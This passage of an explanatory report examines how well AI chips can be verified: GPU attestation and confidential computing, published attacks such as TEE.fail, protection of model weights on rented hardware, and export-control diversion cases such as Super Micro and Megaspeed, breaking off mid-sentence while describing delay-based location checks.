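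The evidence about insiders at TSMC is better, though it comes from a case of theft. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment. Between late 2023 and early 2025, Chen repeatedly asked TSMC employees for confidential information about the 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said the employees let Chen photograph material on etching equipment, which Tokyo Electron could use to improve its machines and win more orders (*Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC*, Taipei Times, 2026). TSMC noticed irregularities through an internal investigation and reported them in July 2025.

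In April 2026, a court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six. The Supreme Court rejected the last appeals by former TSMC employees on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron's local unit received a suspended sentence and had to pay NT$150 million (about $5 million), two thirds of it to TSMC. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre secrets had reached anyone else.

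The engineers misused their access to TSMC's most valuable process for a former colleague over at least a year, though nobody accused them of altering a chip. Tampering would need different access and would in some ways be riskier than photographing documents, because other engineers measure the wafers that come out and could notice a change. But a saboteur might need to act only once. Dorschel and colleagues argue that one person with access to the layout files could swap a few cells, and the rest of the factory would then unknowingly manufacture the altered chip.

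## What a chip's signed identity proves

Imaging a chip's circuits destroys it, so most customers will never try. They can get a different kind of evidence from a working GPU through attestation, its signed statement about its identity and firmware. Nobody can forge that statement without a secret key, but it leaves out much of what a customer would want to know. In October 2025, researchers also showed that someone with physical access to a server could bypass NVIDIA's attestation for less than $1,000.

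### From a fuse to a signature

Attestation depends on pairs of keys. A private key makes signatures, and the matching public key lets anyone check a signature but not make one. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. Attestation also uses *hashes*, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing one character of a file gives a completely different hash, so a customer can compare hashes to check which version of a program a chip is running.

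NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together a fuller account from patents, driver code and the messages between an H100 and its server. The process has six steps.

1. The manufacturer burns the GPU's private key into fuses on the die, where only one small security processor can read it.
2. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. Two more certificates link this one to NVIDIA's *root certificate*, which the company signs itself.
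3. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. Each piece of firmware must pass a similar check before it runs.
4. The GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to make a second pair of keys, so different firmware would give different keys. The original private key signs a certificate for the new pair.
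5. The customer's checking program, called a *verifier*, requests a report. The GPU returns 64 records containing hashes of its firmware and settings, signed with the new private key.
6. The verifier follows the certificates back to its own copy of the root and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of approved hashes and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

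A checked report also includes a random number, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The verifier chooses a new one each time, so nobody can reuse an old report.

This proof depends on the keys higher up the chain staying secure. For its network switches, NVIDIA has a root key, an intermediate key and a separate signing authority for each manufacturing facility. The facility's authority certifies the devices directly. The GPU's chain includes a similar certificate. Someone who took control of one facility's authority could presumably certify fake devices. NVIDIA could revoke that authority, but genuine devices from the same facility would then fail the check too.

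### Joining the processor to the GPU

Attestation identifies a GPU but doesn't hide data from the machine's operator. Confidential computing does that, and it uses attestation to determine whether a machine should receive the data.

A GPU can't do this alone, because programs start on the server's main processor, which then sends work to the GPU. The customer's program therefore runs in a *confidential virtual machine*. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, and whoever runs the hardware can read its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, an Intel or AMD processor encrypts the memory with a key that the operator doesn't have. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

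The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys. When the program sends data to the GPU, the software encrypts it and leaves it in memory that the operator can see. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. NVIDIA says that on Blackwell, the protection can cover up to eight GPUs at once, with encryption on the NVLink connections between them.

The GPU must calculate with the data, so the data has to be readable inside it. Gu and colleagues explain that the data sits unencrypted in the high-bandwidth memory, behind a firewall that blocks access from the rest of the server. A well-equipped thief could try to tap the memory directly, but the memory is in the same package as the processor dies, and the attempt would quite likely ruin the chip.

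The main processor's memory is much easier to reach because it usually comes on modules that a technician can unplug. The processor also handles the data before the GPU does and runs the customer's verifier, so the GPU's protections are of little use if the processor's fail.

### What the protection costs on Blackwell

Confidential computing would be of little use to AI companies if it made their chips much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance on the same work with the protection on and off, using one server with eight B200s.

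| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with well-configured software | under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with badly configured software | 30–40% |

Almost all of the loss comes from communication, because the calculations run at full speed. Sending the GPU one command takes about 16 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 with it off. In a test that simulated a model producing text, each step needed about 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long under protection. When the software bundled the commands, protection made each step only 4 per cent longer. Bundling doesn't help much with training, where the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt every exchange.

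Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may not be neutral, and neither is NVIDIA, whose own benchmark found speeds of up to 98 per cent of normal. But the two results agree, and Asad and Grunseid used a good method, changing only the protection on a single server. The slowdown is probably small enough for companies that run finished models to leave the protection on all the time. The protection also disables some tools that engineers use to diagnose slow programs, because those tools could reveal what a program is doing. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

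### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report answers some questions about a GPU well and others not at all.

| Question | What a valid report shows |
|---|---|
| Does the device have a key that NVIDIA certified? | Yes |
| Did it start with firmware on NVIDIA's approved list? | Yes |
| Is its protected mode on? | Yes |
| Do its circuits match the design? | Nothing |
| Is its firmware free of flaws? | Only which version it is |
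| Are NVIDIA's own signing keys safe? | Nothing, because the check assumes that they are |
| Where is it, and who has it? | Nothing |

The hashes in an attestation report cover firmware and settings, and a circuit can't be hashed. If someone at a foundry altered the masks, every die made from them would have the hidden change, and each could still receive a genuine key and pass every check. Attestation therefore can't replace the slow work of imaging chips, and it doesn't protect against a copied key.

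A thief who stole only NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could make a GPU run harmful firmware, but the firmware's hashes wouldn't match the approved list unless the thief also got them added to it. NVIDIA could both sign harmful firmware and approve its hashes, and a government able to compel NVIDIA could make it do so. The company runs the certificate system for its devices, the service that reports revoked certificates and the service that supplies the approved hashes. An outsider can confirm that a GPU matches what NVIDIA has approved, but gets no independent assessment of whether NVIDIA should have approved it.

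Customers can have a company other than NVIDIA check a GPU's report. Intel offers a service that checks the reports from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU together (Intel, 2026). Customers who use it don't have to rely on NVIDIA's software for the comparison, but the GPU's certificates still come from NVIDIA.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to identify GPUs without any key from the manufacturer. Their program measures how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. On a B200, it found two groups of 74 processing blocks each, with a delay of about 30 clock cycles when data crossed between the two dies. A cloud company that billed for a B200 and supplied an older chip would have trouble imitating this pattern. The method also told two GPUs apart without error, but they were different models, which makes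 the result less impressive. The method gives no information about firmware and keeps nothing secret, but it works on many rented GPUs that don't offer NVIDIA's attestation to customers. Attestation alone can't show where a GPU is, though an exporter could combine it with a separate location check.

### An independent look at NVIDIA's system

Much of NVIDIA's protected mode is closed to outsiders, so the research by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University is unusually useful. They examined six routes that data takes between the processor and an H100, and reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

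The channel for basic control commands encrypted their contents but not their metadata. A dishonest operator could have seen when commands arrived and finished, and might have been able to repeat, drop or reorder some of them. The researchers found smaller gaps in the signals that show when the GPU has finished a task, including erasing its memory. The time some transfers took could also reveal their size. None of the reported gaps directly exposed a model or a customer's data.

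The researchers also tested the firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million addresses in the GPU's control area from outside. With the protection on, 99.78 per cent returned only zeros. Another 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of these 1,042 addresses are for, so the researchers asked the company to explain them.

The researchers learned least about the most important route. Users' data and models travel to the GPU through CUDA, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. The researchers could see that the software obtained encryption keys but had to infer how it probably used them. Their study is good evidence that NVIDIA built a serious system with some unfinished parts, but weaker evidence that the system keeps a model secret. It covered only one H100 at a time because their server did not support the protection across several GPUs.

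### TEE.fail

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company made public the most damaging result, an attack on *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), a general name for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestation reports, even though the processor was fully up to date and passed every official check. With that key, the researchers could sign reports for machines that had no protection.

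NVIDIA's report showed that a genuine GPU was in protected mode somewhere, but did not tie that GPU to the customer's virtual machine. The researchers could therefore present a report from a GPU in another computer as their own, without breaking into any NVIDIA GPU. They ran an unprotected AI chat program that still passed NVIDIA's check. The random number in the report didn't prevent this, because it proves only that the report is new.

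The equipment cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand, whereas earlier research had put the price of a similar setup at around $170,000. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. The team also defeated protections on AMD's newest server processors. Rubin systems use NVIDIA's own Vera processor, which the team didn't test, so it isn't clear whether they have the same weakness.

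The underlying problem is that Intel's server processors use weaker memory encryption than its earlier protected areas on personal computers. Those areas covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Servers need to protect up to a terabyte, and the stronger encryption would slow them down too much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

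None of the three companies promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope, which means Intel never undertook to stop them. AMD took the same position and planned no fix, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA replied that physical security at the data centre and the processor's protections together reduce the risk to its GPUs. Goodin (2025) published that reply in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, along with one from Intel, which said that fully protecting memory would add significantly to customers' costs.

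Other flaws have been easier to repair. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that could have let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security controller. AMD considered this out of scope too, but released updates for it starting in December 2025. An update could fix it, presumably because the flaw was in firmware rather than in fixed circuits.

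Some flaws can be exploited without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one called Fabricked, which let a dishonest cloud company read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports using only software it already controlled. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this. Another study, TDXRay, tracked patterns of memory use inside Intel's confidential virtual machines, which can reveal what a program is doing even if its data stays encrypted. AMD replied that it already treated such techniques as known and out of scope for its own processors.

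The software around the chips can also fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) cites a high-severity flaw from 2026 in attested TLS, which ties an attestation report to an encrypted internet connection. A customer can have a genuine report and still be connected to the wrong machine.

### When physical attacks are out of scope

Leaving out physical attacks makes sense for many cloud customers. A bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company worries mostly about other customers on the same machine, hackers who break into the company's systems and administrators working remotely, none of whom can touch the server. The few people who can must get past guards and cameras, and the company would lose a great deal of business if one of them stole a customer's data. The bank already trusts the company to protect the building, and confidential computing greatly reduces the number of people it has to trust with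 its data.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, accepts this argument but points out how much then depends on the building's security. It estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes, so one dishonest technician left alone briefly might be able to carry it out. A government might also order the cloud company to attack its own servers, and the guards would not prevent that.

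Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the exclusion of physical attacks, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The exclusion is much easier to defend when companies state it clearly, but Goodin found that NVIDIA itself had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Meta and Anthropic had made similar statements about such technology. Many customers would therefore have had reason to expect that protection.

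This weakness defeats the proof when the person under suspicion owns the machine. An owner doesn't have to get past guards or hurry, and can keep trying until an attack works. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a remote user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

The owner can attack a different machine from the one the customer plans to use. If the customer accepts any up-to-date Intel server processor, someone who extracts a key from one of them, anywhere in the world, can use it to vouch for other machines until Intel finds out and revokes it. A customer who accepts only the 2,000 processors in a particular data hall is much safer, because the attacker needs a key from one of those. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun to restrict themselves to known processors or locations.

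Regulators would face the same difficulty if they used attestation to check AI companies. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a company prove facts about a model, such as which data it was trained on, without revealing the data or the model. The system runs on an Intel processor and an H100, and slows common operations by less than 11 per cent. Its design assumes that whoever controls the machine may try to cheat, but does not cover physical attacks. A regulator could rely on the proof if an independent data centre ran the machine. If the company being checked owned the machine, it could use a physical attack to forge the processor's report and make false claims about the training data.

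### Protecting a model on rented chips

An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers often run their models in data centres that belong to someone else. NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure's owner could steal the weights, and it offers confidential computing as a solution.

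In NVIDIA's design, the developer supplies encrypted weights and keeps the key. Before a server can run the model, it has to send its attestation reports to a key service. If the reports pass, the service releases the key into the server's protected memory, where the weights are decrypted. NVIDIA says this protects the model from the platform's operator.

It does protect the model from many of the people who might steal it. A hacker who took over the operator's management software, or a thief who took the disks, would see only encrypted weights. This protection is well worth the 1 to 3 per cent loss in speed.

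But a forged report would lead the service to release the key to an unprotected machine, where the operator could copy everything, including the model's weights. The company would have no way to get them back. The 229-billion-parameter model in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark takes up about 115 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it would fit on a USB stick.

How much a developer should worry depends on who runs the data centre. A large cloud company has strong physical security and would risk its reputation by stealing a customer's model, so a rogue employee or a government order is a more likely threat than the company itself. A small company that rents out GPUs may be just as honest, but the developer has less reason to assume so and may not know who else can enter the building.

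The greatest danger is on a customer's own premises, where NVIDIA wants to make it possible to run the most advanced models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* already lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using the technology to protect model weights on site. Suppose a hospital buys such a server to run a developer's model on patients' records. The hospital can control who gets near the machine, so excluding physical attacks from the security guarantees does little harm to its own secrets. The developer is much less protected, because its model is in a building run by the people the encryption is meant to keep out.

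Developers can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to processors they have approved and by inspecting the buildings that house them. Several proposals would make this easier. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for particular machines, and Intel is working on a similar system in which a platform's owner endorses it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. These are sensible precautions against a stranger with a stolen key, but the owner's signed endorsement doesn't help if the owner is the suspect. Developers would therefore be wise to keep their most valuable models in buildings run by people they already trust.

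## Can the makers tell where their chips end up?

A GPU can prove its identity without revealing where it is, so NVIDIA and the US government mostly follow chips through invoices, shipping papers and occasional visits. This works fairly well for the first sale but much less well after that. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He said the smuggling happened at the level of "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

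### From NVIDIA to the data centre

Some data-centre operators buy GPUs directly from NVIDIA. Others buy complete machines from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or go through resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many small resellers around the world. The distributors rarely deal with the final customer.

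Each party keeps records of its own part of the journey.

| Party | Typical records | What the records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Orders, serial numbers, the first buyer | Who has the chip after a resale |
| Server builder | Serial numbers, delivery address, the buyer's statement of who will use the servers | Whether the servers stayed at that address |
| Distributor or reseller | Invoices, the next buyer | Whether that buyer is the user |
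| Carrier | Waybill, tracking data | Whether the boxes hold what the label says |
| BIS | Licences, export filings | What happened after the export |
| Data-centre operator | Delivery and inventory logs | Whether the logs are honest |

BIS's export filings show the total a customer has received over the years, not what it still has. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but data centres it has approved in advance, known as validated end users, must keep them and report twice a year.

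An investigator could in principle combine all these records, but many belong to foreign companies, and the United States usually needs another government's help to get them. Investigators can also lose track of a chip before it leaves the country. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which prosecutors said he bought from a supplier in North Carolina. The supplier presumably saw this as an ordinary domestic sale. The shipping papers described the goods as adapters and computer servers, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The bank statements of Hsu's company would have revealed far more than its customs forms, because it had almost no assets but had received more than $50 million in transfers linked to China.

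NVIDIA and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. Under BIS's guidance, a company that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it can't protect itself by avoiding the answers, for example by telling sales staff not to discuss what a customer wants the chips for. But it is difficult to prove that a company chose not to know something. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law. BIS can fine them itself, but the Justice Department has to get them extradited before it can put them on trial.

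### Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a TSMC die. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US Commerce Department. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei, and there seems to be no public explanation of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

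Researchers at CSIS wrote in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors, minus those that fail in packaging. Huawei is thought to have produced only about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and many of those probably used these dies.

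TSMC had better information than most companies in this position. It held the full layout and had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei, so its engineers could in principle have compared the two designs. It also knew that a little-known Chinese designer was ordering a very large number of AI dies, which Heim argued was reason enough to refuse the order. But a layout doesn't show who will finally use the chip, and TSMC had apparently accepted what Sophgo told it about the end user.

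The US government responded in November 2024 by telling TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. In January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo and introduced the stricter checks on chip designers that BIS tightened again in November 2026. Foundries also have to send BIS quarterly reports on some of their design customers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, because the law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. It isn't clear whether any fine followed. TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

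This was probably the easiest gap to close, since BIS has only a few advanced foundries to supervise. It also left physical evidence in every processor Huawei sold. A smuggled NVIDIA GPU, by contrast, is a genuine product, so opening it up would reveal nothing unusual.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro with conspiring to send its servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which has since cut ties with all three.

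The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment alleging that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought. The department gives a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth went to China.

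When Super Micro's compliance staff came to check in August 2025, prosecutors say, the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of Super Micro servers, some of the thousands they used in the scheme. The defendants allegedly displayed some of the same replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

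Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, including one of obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain allegations. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had given only limited help, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

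If the allegations are true, checking the paperwork more carefully would have achieved little, because the people behind the scheme prepared the false documents themselves and could make them consistent. The inspectors would have been wrong to treat a sticker as proof of what was inside the box. A replica can't sign an attestation report, so switching on a few randomly chosen servers and requesting reports should have exposed the fraud. But inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was passing their request to the real GPU in China, much as TEE.fail used a report borrowed from a GPU in another computer.

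### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company whose data centres in South-East Asia have served Chinese clients. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked NVIDIA for its records of sales to the company, and a month later NVIDIA put it on an internal no-sell list. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026.

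Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no US authority has publicly found that it diverted chips. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. That judgement of risk doesn't require proof of a past offence. The Justice Department's criminal investigation continues, and Malaysia is checking whether chips that Megaspeed brought into the country have left it.

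NVIDIA had tried to find out for itself. In November 2025 Huang said that it had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that senators read this statement back to him a year later. In 2026 he said that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. But he told the Senate that new computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, and that NVIDIA came to suspect Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". These statements can all be true if NVIDIA counted only the GPUs in use and so missed the boxed ones, which were the easiest to ship elsewhere.

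Huang worded his opening statement to the House two days earlier just as carefully (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). He said that NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. This matches the legal test, which depends on what the seller knew, but reveals little about where the chips went. In her opening statement at the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that some of Megaspeed's chips had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still looking.

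An inspector could have roughly checked the number of GPUs from the electricity supply. In April 2026 a landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract for 68.4 megawatts of capacity. If 20,000 H100s need about 25 megawatts, that would run about 55,000. At $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $4.6 billion would buy between 74,000 and 123,000 GPUs. The difference is not evidence of smuggling, because Megaspeed had other sites and may have spent some of the money on other equipment. But it means that counting the GPUs in one building could not have shown whether any had been smuggled.

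### The crisis at NVIDIA

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was gathering information for China while in a close relationship with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. The two Huangs are not related. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "unsubstantiated", according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. US prosecutors have not publicly charged her. In November the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Singaporean authorities had questioned her in 2025 and decided there was too little evidence of a crime, though they suspected that she had played down her role at Megaspeed.

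NVIDIA opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It said at the start that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or its own secrets. Huang resigned on 12 November, as questions about his conduct grew. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, after President Trump had intervened on his behalf. Huang testified that Vice-President JD Vance had assured the board that Huang's return would not endanger national security, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

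Huang told senators on 3 December that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. He admitted that he had not told the board or the government about the relationship. Even if she was not a spy, the relationship was a serious conflict of interest, because her company was a large customer under investigation for smuggling. He said he learned of the government's investigation in 2024 but only later found out that his general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

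It is also unclear who at NVIDIA was supposed to act on such warnings. House members said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. NVIDIA has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has sent the company subpoenas, though a person familiar with the investigations told NPR that NVIDIA is not a target.

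Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the blacklisting of Megaspeed lacks the usual footnote extending such a ban to foreign-made products. TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right about advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them worldwide, but McGuire's point may still matter for slower ones.

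### Doubtful buyers with valid licences

A chip can also reach a questionable user without smuggling. The H200s that Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell to China should have the best paper trail, because BIS reviews the companies involved and the chips pass through the United States. Yet New York Times reporters found that two of the approved companies had no visible presence at their listed addresses, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

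BIS had approved two companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. New Matrix was 17 months old, and its listed address in Beijing was empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm that the US government blacklisted in 2024. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, which the US government blacklisted for working with the Chinese military. Analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front and that Maginfra was probably an offshoot of Inspur, but neither claim has been proved.

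Two approved buyers have more visible businesses but also military connections. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology works partly from a data centre owned by Range, a cloud company that has served military contractors. Several Yindun executives are relatives of Range's founder. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of a state-owned company that supplies the Chinese military. Neither of the two buyers answered the newspaper's questions, and nor did Maginfra.

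These links don't show that any of the companies broke its licence terms, and few of the H200s have been delivered. But the reporters relied largely on company records and visits to the addresses, and BIS could have made the same checks before approving any of the companies. Even perfect shipping papers wouldn't show who controls the company that received the chips.

### How many chips are smuggled?

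Nobody has a good count of smuggled AI chips. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is about 3.5 per cent of the four million Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA shipped outside China up to October 2025, a share that would be hard to notice in NVIDIA's sales totals.

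Later evidence suggests the bottom of the range is too low, at least for 2025. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's chips reached China in about three months that spring and summer. The $510 million in the Super Micro indictment falls within the same period, and would have bought between 8,000 and 14,000 GPUs at the server prices used above. If the allegation is correct, one scheme moved roughly as many chips in a few weeks as the low estimate gives for all of 2024.

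Researchers who trace individual shipments report much smaller figures. C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA chips moving along smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. The figure includes only deals that left a trail, so it is not a total for all smuggling.

Smuggling is also easy to confuse with renting. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers had trained their latest models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't let them import. They might have used smuggled chips, or rented chips abroad that never had to enter China. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, expects remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026).

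### Visits, videos and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because people can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. They think the checks mainly help confirm that American companies aren't selling directly to banned customers. Background checks on buyers work better, since software can search company filings for links to blacklisted firms. Such background checks might have flagged New Matrix, but they can't show what a buyer does after delivery.

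On-site inspections get a high rating, but the dummy servers show that their reliability depends heavily on what the inspectors do. Inspectors should check the identity of everyone they meet, test whether the machines work and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. An inspector can make faking harder by giving the staff unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack.

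A cleverer idea is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those GPUs to a nearby US embassy or consulate. By the sampling formula used earlier for opening chips, if an owner had diverted one GPU in ten, 29 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of requesting at least one diverted GPU. Unlike inspection under a microscope, this doesn't destroy the chips, and it wouldn't disrupt a large data centre much. One American supercomputing centre already replaces about 0.45 per cent of its GPUs each year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would replace 45 a year.

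The main difficulty is that BIS has no central register of who owns which chip, and it would need one to know whom to ask. Embassy staff would also have to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. A smuggler with a few missing GPUs might fly one back in time for an inspection, but could hardly fly back thousands.

BIS doesn't have enough staff for any of this. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA has promised to do its own physical checks after delivery, but hasn't said what would happen to a customer who refused. NVIDIA is well placed to do these checks because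 it knows the serial numbers and can withhold future supplies. But it loses a customer whenever it finds something wrong, so an outside auditor would be more convincing.

Even honest and thorough inspectors mostly visit the places that companies tell them about. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. An inspector in Malaysia can confirm that GPUs are missing from a warehouse, but finding them in China would take an informant, an intelligence agency or a careless seller.

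## Can a chip's location be checked without creating a way to disable it?

A GPU can help show where it is by replying to a message over the internet, and this doesn't require a way to switch it off. The computer that checks the location only has to verify the reply and time it. NVIDIA has released software partly for this purpose, and Congress may soon require some kind of check on exported AI chips. It is less clear how well such checks work against an owner who wants to evade them, or whether they would make a kill switch easier to add later.

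### Timing a signed reply

In *delay-based verification*, a trusted computer (called a landmark server) at a known location sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU signs the number with its secret attestation key and returns it. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the exchange took.

The time sets an upper limit on the distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signals have covered at most

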